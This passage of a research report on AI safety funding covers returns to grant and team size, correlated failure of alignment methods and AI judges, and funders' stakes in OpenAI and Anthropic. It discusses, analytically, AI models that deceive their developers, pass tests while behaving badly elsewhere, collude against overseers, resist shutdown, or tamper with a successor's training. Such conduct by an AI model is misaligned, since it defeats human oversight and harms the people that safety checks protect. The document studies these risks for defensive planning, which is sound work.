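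Wu and colleagues found that papers became steadily less disruptive as teams grew. A single author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5 per cent, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5 per cent. About two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject. However, small teams that acknowledged money from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. A funder who pays for small teams may therefore not get work as disruptive as small teams produce on average, perhaps because reviewers choose safe proposals or because researchers feel bound by their plans.

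In 2025 Petersen and colleagues found that this pattern largely disappeared once they allowed for the numbers of references and citations. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argued that it mostly reflects the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more sources, and a paper with more sources gives later authors more chances to cite one of them, which lowers D whatever the paper contributed. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They then scored each paper against one source at a time and averaged the results. By this measure, average disruption rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure was also much better than D at distinguishing prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones.

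Lin, Yang and Wu replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026) that the new measure wrongly scores important developments as disruptions. Their main example is a Nobel-winning experiment from 1995 that created an exotic state of matter in sodium atoms, soon after another group had done so in rubidium. The experiment's D is −0.55, but its score on the new measure is +0.61 because that measure averages in many minor sources that later authors rarely cited. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with a negative D, 106 scored positive on the new measure. Lin and colleagues also found that larger teams' papers were more strongly developmental even when the number of references was the same.

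Their reply supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas more often. It gives much weaker evidence that small teams produce more of the most disruptive work, because they examined only the lowest scores in their test with equal reference lists. Until researchers agree on how to measure disruption, team size is a poor reason to favour small grants or large ones. As Lin and colleagues note, major discoveries can also develop earlier work, so a safety funder has reason to fund both disruptive work and work that develops existing ideas.

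### Whom to fund may matter more than how much

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or less administrative work. They used the answers to estimate how productive each professor expected to be. Within a broad field, a professor at the 90th percentile expected to produce about 52 times as much from the same resources as one at the 10th percentile.

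In one model, redistributing existing research money and administrative duties within each field could raise total output by about 130 to 160 per cent. Without redistribution, funders would have to spend about 40 per cent more, or $14 billion a year, to get the same gain. The best distribution of money was about as unequal as the real one. The gain came mostly from giving large budgets to different people, so equal grants would miss much of it.

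These figures are based on hypothetical choices and researchers' beliefs about themselves, and Bertolotti and colleagues regard them as upper bounds. Funders also can't learn much from the model about which researchers should get more money, because publications, past grants and other observable characteristics explained only a small part of the misallocation. Researchers with strong records on these measures tended to have slightly too much money already.

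Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20 per cent and found that reviewers' scores poorly predicted which would be productive. But their data left out most of the rejected applications, so reviewers may be able to separate good proposals from bad ones even if they cannot rank the good ones.

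Wang avoided that problem by studying 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, many of which later appeared elsewhere. Picking the rejected papers with the highest average scores gave better citation results than a lottery. Picking papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did was about as good as a lottery when the extra places equalled 10 per cent of the number accepted. Papers are easier to judge than proposals, and Wang could trace later citations for only about 70 per cent of the rejected papers. Still, the result gives safety funders a reason to treat a single enthusiastic reviewer's vote as a small gamble, even though ARPA-E's managers did no worse in the short term by backing proposals that divided experts.

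Random assignment would give stronger evidence. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a ballot to choose among applications that pass an initial review, so comparing winners with losers could show the effect of receiving a grant. To measure the effect of grant size, a funder would also have to randomize how much each winner receives. A safety funder with fifty acceptable applicants could do this cheaply by giving a randomly chosen half twice as much as the rest.

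### Counting papers, people and ideas

Paper and citation counts are poor measures of scientific progress. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) compares the output of education researchers before and after they won grants from the US National Science Foundation. The researchers published more papers after winning grants, but their average citations per paper did not rise, and there was strong evidence that they fell in three of the foundation's divisions. The grants therefore look successful by number of papers but possibly unsuccessful by average citations.

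The gap is wider for AI safety, since a test that leads a developer to delay a dangerous release may never appear in a journal. Citation counts also tend to undervalue unusual work, which is much of what a funder hopes to get by diversifying. Aagaard and colleagues think the measured benefits of spreading money are therefore too low. That is plausible, but large projects can also produce things that citations don't measure, such as trained students and shared data.

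Most of these studies cannot show whether spreading money over more people funds more ideas. Madsen and Aagaard (2020) measured concentration by researcher and by topic separately in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*. They examined nearly 20,000 grants from fifteen Danish funders and found that the money was heavily concentrated both on a few researchers and on a few topics. Funding more researchers would not necessarily fund more topics, so a safety funder who splits one large grant among twenty groups may still be backing a single approach.

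### Research that needs a great deal of computing

Most of the evidence comes from North America, and nearly half the papers in the review cover medical research. A biomedical laboratory's grant pays largely for staff, students and supplies. Its diminishing returns can be explained by the laboratory head's limited time to supervise people and by the extra coordination and grant applications that a larger group needs. Safety researchers who work on theory or run small experiments on freely available models face similar limits. The case for many moderate grants probably holds for them, though not at Berg's exact figures, which describe American biologists in 2006.

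Research on large models can depend much more on equipment, and the Canadian studies mostly left out equipment funding. In Canada a separate foundation pays for major equipment and buildings. Mongeon and colleagues excluded its grants, while Fortin and Currie recorded only whether a researcher had one. Their results therefore describe the return on funding for running costs, often for researchers whose equipment was funded separately.

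The evidence for small grants and small teams is also weaker in the fields closest to AI. In Quebec, natural sciences and engineering were the only fields where the estimate for highly cited papers rose above 1 when the outliers were removed. Engineering and computing were exceptions to the pattern that Wu and colleagues found, possibly because their database left out conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their best work.

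Fortin and Currie's formula needs only a small change to include a large fixed cost. Suppose a team must spend c on computing before it can learn anything, and the rest of its grant has diminishing returns, so its output is a(F − c)ᵇ. Output per dollar is then highest when

F = c / (1 − b).

If b is 0.4, a team with fixed costs of $30,000 should receive $50,000, and a team that needs $3 million of computing should receive $5 million. Returns diminish equally steeply for both teams once they have paid their fixed costs. The donor's two hundred grants of $5 million would be the right size for the second kind of team but far too large for the first.

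The funder may be able to lower the fixed cost instead. Buying computing time for everyone saves less than buying a shared microscope, because each experiment uses up some of that time. But one group could spend $3 million training a model with a deliberately hidden flaw, and fifty others could then test their methods on it for a small fraction of that. This would concentrate the funder's spending on computing while still spreading money across many researchers. However, the usefulness of all fifty groups' tests would depend on how closely the planted flaw resembled a real one.

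## Whether AI safety methods fail together

A funder who pays fifty groups to develop safety methods could end up with fifty methods that fail in the same situation. That would defeat the purpose of defence in depth, which is to use several protections at once and stay safe even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that engineers rely on this principle in nearly every safety-critical industry, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both adopted it.

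Safety engineers often picture protections as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. In Dung and Mai's example, ten methods each fail one time in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance is still one in ten, and a developer would be ten times safer with a single method that fails one time in a hundred.

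### The risk that extra methods cannot remove

Real methods probably fall somewhere between these extremes. In a simple model, there is a probability c that a shared cause defeats every method. Otherwise, each method fails independently with probability f. All n methods then fail with probability

c + (1 − c)fⁿ.

If c is 0.05 and f is 0.1, the risk is 0.145 with one method, 0.0595 with two and 0.051 with three. It never falls below 0.05, however many methods the developer adds. With three methods in place, adding a fourth would lower the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points, while halving c would lower it by 2.5 points, about 29 times as much.

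AI safety methods might fail together if an AI system can tell when researchers are testing it. If the system behaves well only during tests, it will pass many tests as easily as one. Adding more methods of the same kind therefore soon brings little benefit, as with adding vaccine candidates that all use the same technology.

The formula applies when any one working method is enough to prevent harm, but not when each method does a different part of one job.

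Teams that work separately can still fail in the same way. Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 test of this idea by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Later research traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake. The teams all work from one specification, and programmers with similar training tend to misread its unclear parts in the same way.

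Combining methods still helps when their failures are only partly independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three programs written by AI agents cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites research in which combining different AI models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

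### Seven methods and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai tried to work out which conditions could defeat which alignment methods. They considered seven conditions:

- Cost: developers cannot or will not pay the method's safety tax.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in a sudden jump.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
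- Collusion: AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people instead.
- Emergent misalignment: training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other areas.
- Evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing one, so feedback becomes unreliable.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in unfamiliar situations.

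They then judged seven methods against each condition.

| Method | How it should make AI safer | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely | All except cost and collusion |
| AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers, using rules that people wrote | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, which learns to do better than the supervisor | All except cost |
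| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person picks the winner | All except deception, though cost is uncertain |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and alter them | Deception and generalisation |
| Scientist AI | The system explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals | Cost, and possibly capability and collusion |
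| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined work, and repeats the process | Cost and generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest methods to add to developers' existing training, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Even if a developer used them together, any one of five conditions could make all three fail. They share these weaknesses because they all adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and they all depend on somebody being able to tell good answers from bad ones.

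The methods with different weaknesses tend to sacrifice more capability. Scientist AI and iterated amplification largely abandon the usual way of training, so the resulting systems would probably be less capable for some time. Combining debate with representation engineering sacrifices less. Debate could expose a deceptive model, and representation engineering covers most of the conditions that debate does not. Dung and Mai therefore want much more research on fitting debate into ordinary training. As far as they know, nobody has yet done this with a leading general-purpose model.

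By the same ratings, representation engineering and Scientist AI would together cover all seven conditions. But on cost, unlike the other six conditions, one method's strength does not make up for the other's weakness. If developers reject Scientist AI because of its cost, they are left with representation engineering alone and have no protection against deception or dangerous generalisation.

The ratings are Dung and Mai's own judgements, which they call highly exploratory, and their table and text disagree in places. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a weakness of iterated amplification, but in the text they warn that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, the method has four weaknesses instead of two and looks much less attractive. The table and the text describing representation engineering both list generalisation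 as a weakness of that method, but the paper's discussion names deception as the only one. If the discussion is right, representation engineering shares no weakness with debate, but if the table is right, a model that generalises badly could cause both to fail.

These ratings are not enough to calculate c because they do not include how likely each condition is or how often a method would fail under it. Even if two methods are both vulnerable to deception, they might miss different deceptions. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety testing, which could add protection with different weaknesses. A funder can best use their analysis as a list of questions to ask about each grant.

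### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Researchers have better evidence on whether AI models make the same mistakes. This matters for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another's work, and the check fails if both models make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Some of the difference may be because some wrong options were more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. After adjustment for accuracy, coming from the same company raised agreement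 by only about 2 percentage points on these questions.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, the stronger model gained more when its supervisor's mistakes differed from its own. Similarity between models could therefore weaken two of the methods Dung and Mai list: weak-to-strong training and AI feedback, which relies on one model judging another.

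The problem persists in much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as unrelated judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

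n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The three models were therefore worth about 1.4 independent judges, and no number of judges this similar would be worth more than 1.8. The result was nearly the same on 300 pairs from a dataset about the safety of AI answers.

Using models from several companies hardly helped. On the 400 general pairs, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. A funder who supports a second frontier developer partly to get an independent check on the first may therefore get much less independence than they expect.

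Other recent studies also find that AI models tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older GPT, Claude and Gemini models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

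### How often every model is wrong

A developer that needs only one protection to work is left unprotected only when they all fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often AI models all fail the same question, and used the same shared-cause formula to explain the results. All 67 models, from 21 companies, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent). In a smaller test, 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 programming problems.

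How often every model failed the same question depended heavily on the task. When models had to write their own answers to 79 science questions, there were 10 that every model got wrong. When the same questions were multiple choice, there were almost none, perhaps because with so many models, at least one will usually guess correctly. These rates are uncertain because they come from very few failures, and the rate for mathematics could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. An error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

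Chen proves that comparing models two at a time cannot reveal how often they all fail together, and the same is true of safety methods. Suppose methods A, B and C each fail half the time, and any two of them fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if their failures were independent. All three might fail together a quarter of the time, with exactly one failing the rest of the time. Or all three might never fail together, with exactly two failing three quarters of the time and none failing the rest of the time. A funder who wants to know how well a set of methods protects people has to test the whole set on the same cases.

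How a developer combines the methods matters too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. If a safety system stops whenever any one method raises an alarm, the other methods can't outvote a correct alarm, but the system also stops for every false one.

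### Accuracy can matter more than difference

Choosing more varied models has so far produced modest gains. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models construct their text by measuring how well their answers compress together. They then chose groups of five models that differed as much as possible. When these groups answered by majority vote, they got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because models from all 20 companies in their data are so alike.

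Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two checkers each accept 20 per cent of false claims, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. They will both accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. Making the checkers more different by reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent, but it helps more to keep ρ at 0.36 and make them more accurate. If each accepts 15 per cent of false claims, they will both accept 6.8 per cent.

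The real results were similar. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Reading internal activity instead of written answers cut the rate from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent, but only because the internal readings were more accurate; their errors were at least as strongly correlated as those in the written answers.

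All these experiments used questions with known answers, and no model was trying to get past a safeguard. A model that was trying would look for weaknesses that several safeguards share, so failures could coincide more often than in ordinary tests. Very different safety methods might fail together less often than the models tested, because two language models are much more alike than, say, a mathematical proof and a human reviewer. The experiments show that separate companies and names do not guarantee independence, but they cannot show how often very different methods would fail together.

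### Counting weaknesses instead of grants

A funder can apply this by listing the conditions under which each project she supports could fail. If she has made ten grants to improve human feedback and two to improve AI feedback, then by Dung and Mai's ratings all twelve projects could fail under the same five conditions. A thirteenth grant for a method that still works under one of those conditions would diversify her funding more than the last eleven did. She should give likely conditions more weight than remote ones, rather than simply count them.

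Safety methods with different names can be very similar. Researchers proposed "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, to supplement training that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests. Goel and colleagues cite later research that found the two methods work in much the same way. They suggest that grantmakers could compare models after different safety treatments to check whether projects that look like separate bets really are.

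Adding a weaker method can reduce risk more than adding a stronger one if the weaker method fails for different reasons from those already in use. Suppose a developer already uses two methods from the earlier example, with a joint risk of 5.95 per cent. Adding a third method of the same kind lowers this to 5.1 per cent. Adding a different method that fails half the time, but is unaffected by the shared cause, lowers it to 3 per cent. Even if the different method failed 85 per cent of the time, it would still reduce the risk more than the third similar method.

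This does not hold if the developer has only one method. A second method of the same kind would lower the risk from 14.5 per cent to 5.95 per cent, while the unreliable but different method would lower it only to 7.25 per cent. A new field may therefore do best to develop one good method and a similar backup before looking for something unusual.

Hossain and colleagues found that adding five less accurate open models to six leading ones doubled the group's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But on the general questions, the larger group's majority vote was only slightly more accurate, at 91.5 per cent compared with 90 per cent for the six, and GPT, Claude and Grok alone did better, at 93.3 per cent. Because every judge had an equal vote, the weaker ones sometimes outvoted the stronger.

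Funders could pay for similar measurements of safety methods. *AuditBench* (2026) compares tools for finding hidden behaviours that researchers have trained into models. One tool worked well on a different set of behaviours, and identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 attempts. Tools that read a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained one way, but made almost no difference on models trained another way. If researchers also published which cases every tool missed, funders could see where a new method would help most.

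A funder can also support research on a shared cause of failure. Six of the seven methods are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, so a better understanding of how models behave in unfamiliar situations could make all six more reliable. This research would lower c in the formula, which adding more methods of the same kind cannot do.

### Will developers use the unusual methods?

A safety method protects people only if developers use it. Developers in a race avoid costly precautions, and Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to pay for Scientist AI or iterated amplification. They suggest that publicly funded projects might instead. A critic could reasonably argue that a funder should improve the methods developers already use, even if those methods share weaknesses.

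The answer depends on how many ordinary methods developers already use. In the example with two, adding a third that developers would certainly use lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points. The different method would lower it by 3 points, so it is the better investment if there is more than about a 29 per cent chance that developers will use it. If they already use three ordinary methods, a 4 per cent chance is enough, because a fourth would add so little. Developers also have commercial reasons to pay for better human feedback, which makes their products more useful, so that work needs a safety funder's money less.

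The funder can also make adoption more likely. She could pay for research that makes an unusual method cheaper or turns it into an addition to ordinary models. The designers of Scientist AI, for example, hope it could also act as a guardrail for more conventional systems. Or she could favor methods that are both different and cheap, such as representation engineering, which Dung and Mai rate as both.

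An unused method may still be valuable as a reserve. If models began to resist shutdown, developers might adopt a method whose drawbacks they will not accept today, much as Groves went back to thermal diffusion when the other methods were in trouble. A small team could keep the method ready for far less than it would cost to deploy. But developers can switch only if they notice the problem in time, so a reserve offers the least protection against a model that hides its aims.

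## What happened when safety funders backed frontier developers

A funder who wants developers to use an unusual safety method would find this easier with a say in how one of them is run. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. In 2021, Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested far more the next year. Documents from the time show some of what these funders hoped for, but nobody can observe how the two companies would have developed without their support.

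### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In early 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit little more than a year old. It asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal to give it $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it liked. Under the proposal, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director.

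Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended more on its partnership with OpenAI than on anything the money would buy. It thought transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, might arrive within 20 years, in which case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and early analysis of policy problems. Open Philanthropy also expected a close relationship to be useful in many possible futures, whereas a grant for one line of research would help only if that line turned out to matter.

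Open Philanthropy's three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI was eight times what it gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit working on the theory of alignment, which received $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017). Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the OpenAI grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. By that count, a funder known for supporting many approaches had put more than half its AI safety money into one developer.

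Hoffman doubted that OpenAI wanted the money. Its founders had already announced $1 billion in pledges, so $30 million added little. He concluded that OpenAI was mainly gaining an endorsement as a safety organisation. Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, remembers a friendlier negotiation. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described OpenAI's Sam Altman as inviting Open Philanthropy to join in, with no resentment if it declined. The accounts differ on motives, but in both of them OpenAI could have managed without the grant.

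Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably made the partnership easier to arrange, but they also made Open Philanthropy's favourable judgement of OpenAI's leaders less independent.

### What the board seat achieved

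OpenAI soon needed much more money than Open Philanthropy had given. In early 2018 OpenAI announced that it was broadening its base of funders to pay for staff and computing power. The next year it created a for-profit company and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. The Amodeis left and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, gave up his seat on OpenAI's board that year because of the conflict of interest, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board.

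In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not make the decision last when both the staff and Microsoft opposed it. A funder who pays for a board seat should therefore ask who could override its votes.

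The board seat may have done more good in ordinary meetings. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging other leaders to think about them. He also said that influence on a board is hard to prove and that he did not know what he could legally share. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask each year whether the partnership had led to concrete changes in OpenAI's activities. That was the right test, but outsiders cannot check examples that are kept private.

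Critics suspect that the grant also sped up AI. Moskovitz replies that OpenAI would certainly have started without it. He thinks OpenAI would most likely have either raised its next round sooner and become a for-profit company earlier, or received more money from its first donors. He hopes that the grant slowed progress slightly.

The critics' argument can still hold if breakthroughs depend on luck. Suppose each $1 million of experiments has an independent 1 per cent chance of a result that attracts major investors. A laboratory with $100 million has a 63 per cent chance of at least one such result, and a further $30 million grant raises this to 73 per cent. But if the laboratory already has access to $500 million, the same grant adds only about 0.2 percentage points. The size of the speed-up therefore depends on how much of the pledged $1 billion OpenAI could have collected, and how quickly.

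If other donors would have replaced Open Philanthropy's $30 million, the grant neither sped up OpenAI's research nor paid for extra safety research there. Its whole value then came from the board seat and the relationship with OpenAI. Supporters who use this argument to discount the harm cannot also count extra safety research as a benefit.

### The first investors in Anthropic

Dario Amodei approached Tallinn for money in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026). Tallinn had funded AI safety work for years and had earlier invested in DeepMind, partly to keep track of what it was doing. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the foundation Center for Emerging Risk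 Research also took part.

Anthropic told these investors and the public that it would focus on research for the time being. It planned to make large models more reliable, develop tools for understanding how they work, and integrate human feedback more closely into their training. Investors could reasonably have thought they were funding a safety laboratory that also needed to train large models.

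At first Anthropic showed some of the restraint its backers wanted. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Holding Claude back may have delayed the race by a few months, but Anthropic could not prevent it alone.

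Tallinn had mixed feelings about the developer he had helped to start. In 2023 he said it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that creating another frontier developer was also proliferation. By December 2026 he wanted developers to stop training new models altogether. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) quotes him as saying "that process needs to stop". He would let people keep using existing models while they prepared for the next steps, according to *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (Daily Baltic, 2026).

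He addressed this demand to the whole industry, so he doesn't necessarily regret the investment. The demand does count against the common worry that owning shares in a developer will stop a safety funder from criticising it, since a moratorium on training could cost him a great deal of money. But even though he led the company's first funding round, he now has to make his case through the BBC, like anybody else.

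Anthropic's founders had led some of OpenAI's best-known research and could probably have raised money elsewhere, perhaps from people who cared less about safety. They might also have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or left for a university. The early investors can take credit for Anthropic's safety research only if the founders could not have raised the money elsewhere, or if these investors made the company more careful than others would have. They escape blame for adding another company to the AI race only if the founders would have found the money anyway.

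### FTX's stake

Anthropic had about 40 employees in April 2022, when it announced its second large funding round, of $580 million. It named Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX, as the lead investor. FTX supplied about $500 million of the total. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, also invested, as did Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

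Bankman-Fried was then one of the largest new donors to AI safety, so he had charitable as well as financial reasons to invest in Anthropic. He supplied most of the money in the funding round but got no formal say in the company. Amodei later explained that he had seen warning signs, kept Bankman-Fried off the board and sold him non-voting shares. That decision protected Anthropic when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had been spending his customers' deposits.

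The bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the proceeds to repay creditors. The investment more than doubled in value in two years, but none of the profit went to safety research. The shares would have been worth tens of billions of dollars if the managers had been able to hold them until Anthropic's listing.

FTX's half-billion-dollar investment in Anthropic was probably the hardest of the early investments to replace. At the time, ChatGPT did not exist, Anthropic had no product, and few investors were offering that much to research companies of its size. If the money did buy Anthropic a place at the frontier, FTX's customers unknowingly paid for both the safety research and the extra competition that followed. Even someone who thinks Anthropic has been good for the world has no reason to recommend using customers' money without their knowledge.

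### Access, example and profit

Supporters of backing a developer argue that it gives safety researchers access to the strongest models, lets a careful company influence its rivals and the government, and may earn money for later grants. In 2017, Open Philanthropy relied mainly on the first two arguments, and experience since then supports each to some extent.

Researchers do need access to developers' internal work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside tests of a finished model come too late, because a dangerous model might do harm while the developer is still using it privately, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo wants outside evaluators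 to have the same access as employees. But evaluators can negotiate this without anyone buying shares in the company, so the need for access is a weaker argument for investing than it was in 2017.

Rivals sometimes follow a careful developer's example. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how Anthropic promised in 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Altman responded by promising the same for OpenAI. OpenAI's programme turned out to be more limited than Altman had promised. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House accord it signed in September, so government pressure may deserve part of the credit.

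The argument from profit is strengthened by the timing of the returns. AI shares should rise most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is likely to be most urgent. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and $1 million of safety work does 3 units of good if progress is fast and 1 unit if it is slow. A foundation has $100 million to invest and will spend the proceeds on safety work. Ordinary shares would grow to $150 million either way, enough to do 300 units of good on average. AI shares would grow to $280 million if progress is fast and shrink to $20 million if it is slow. Their average value is also $150 million, but the proceeds would do 430 units of good on average. Some funders call this mission hedging. Diminishing returns to safety spending would reduce the advantage.

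The money also has to arrive in time. Investors in 2021 waited five years for a public market in their shares. A grant made that year could have trained researchers who would be experienced by now, and later profits cannot make up for that lost time. Share prices are also volatile. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares went on sale at $83 and reached $114.99 on the first day. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97. A foundation whose shares were worth $1 billion at the day's high had about $845 million by the close, a drop equal to at least a fifth of what all philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

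Critics reply that these benefits come with a faster race. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with safety as a central aim and took safety funders' money, and they now compete in the kind of race modelled earlier. Supporters answer that Google and others would soon have reached the same capabilities, and that the frontier would have less safety research without Anthropic. Both claims are plausible, but they depend on how many months the extra competition took off the timetable and how much safety work could have been done in those months, and nobody has measured either.

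Critics have a stronger case about control. A safety funder's influence is greatest when a developer is small, and it shrinks as the developer raises money from others. Open Philanthropy held a seat on OpenAI's board for four years. One of its staff, Luke Muehlhauser, also sat on Anthropic's board but left in 2024. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists Amazon and Google among the investors who made fortunes from the listing. Both companies sell AI services and want Anthropic to keep buying their computing power. A funder who thinks influence matters most in the final years before very powerful AI should expect to have lost it by then, unless the developer's legal structure protects it.

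### What another billion dollars would change

The $124 million that Tallinn and others invested in Anthropic in 2021 was enough to start a frontier developer. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which implies operating costs of about $190 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic now spends $124 million about every 16 hours, and the donor's $1 billion would cover about five days.

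If she bought shares on the stock market instead, her money would go to the sellers, not to Anthropic. Her purchase might raise the share price very slightly, making it cheaper for the company to raise money later. At the listing valuation, she would own less than 0.07 per cent of a company whose founders jointly hold a controlling vote. She could buy newly issued shares if the company sold more, but it raised $81.3 billion in November without her money.

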